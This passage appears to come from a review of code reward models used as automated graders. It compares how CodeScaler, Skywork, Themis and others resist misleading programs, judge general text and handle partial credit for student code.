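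CodeScaler was, however, clearly better than the general-purpose Skywork model at resisting tricks meant to mislead a judge. When Paul and colleagues used pairs of programs containing such tricks, CodeScaler chose correctly in 72% to 75% of cases, depending on the programming language, against 57% to 58% for Skywork. Zhu and colleagues also found that CodeScaler beat Skywork on a separate benchmark, by 3.3 points on code, 2.4 on chat and 4.9 on mathematics, so training on code evaluation hadn't made it a worse judge of ordinary text.

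It is an open question whether a grader should be trained from a general-purpose or a code-specialised model. Themis started from Qwen3, while *ReCode* (2025) describes reward models built from Qwen2.5-Coder. Training Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder on the same pairs would test this directly.

Jiang and colleagues describe OpenAI's CriticGPT as trained to find bugs through reinforcement learning, with a reward model that can assess how serious a bug is. A critic like this could help a teacher who wants reasons for a mark, but CriticGPT wasn't among the 26 judges in their benchmark, so its results can't be compared with those of RM-R1 or the general-purpose models there.

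Partial credit is probably the biggest weakness of current reward models for marking student work. Paul and colleagues found that most of them could hardly distinguish degrees of partial correctness, although the larger Themis models and a few others could. The evidence is thin, because the relevant part of the test has only 37 pairs. But the weakness would make sense for a model like CodeScaler, which was trained on pairs that counted a program as bad whether it failed one test or all of them.
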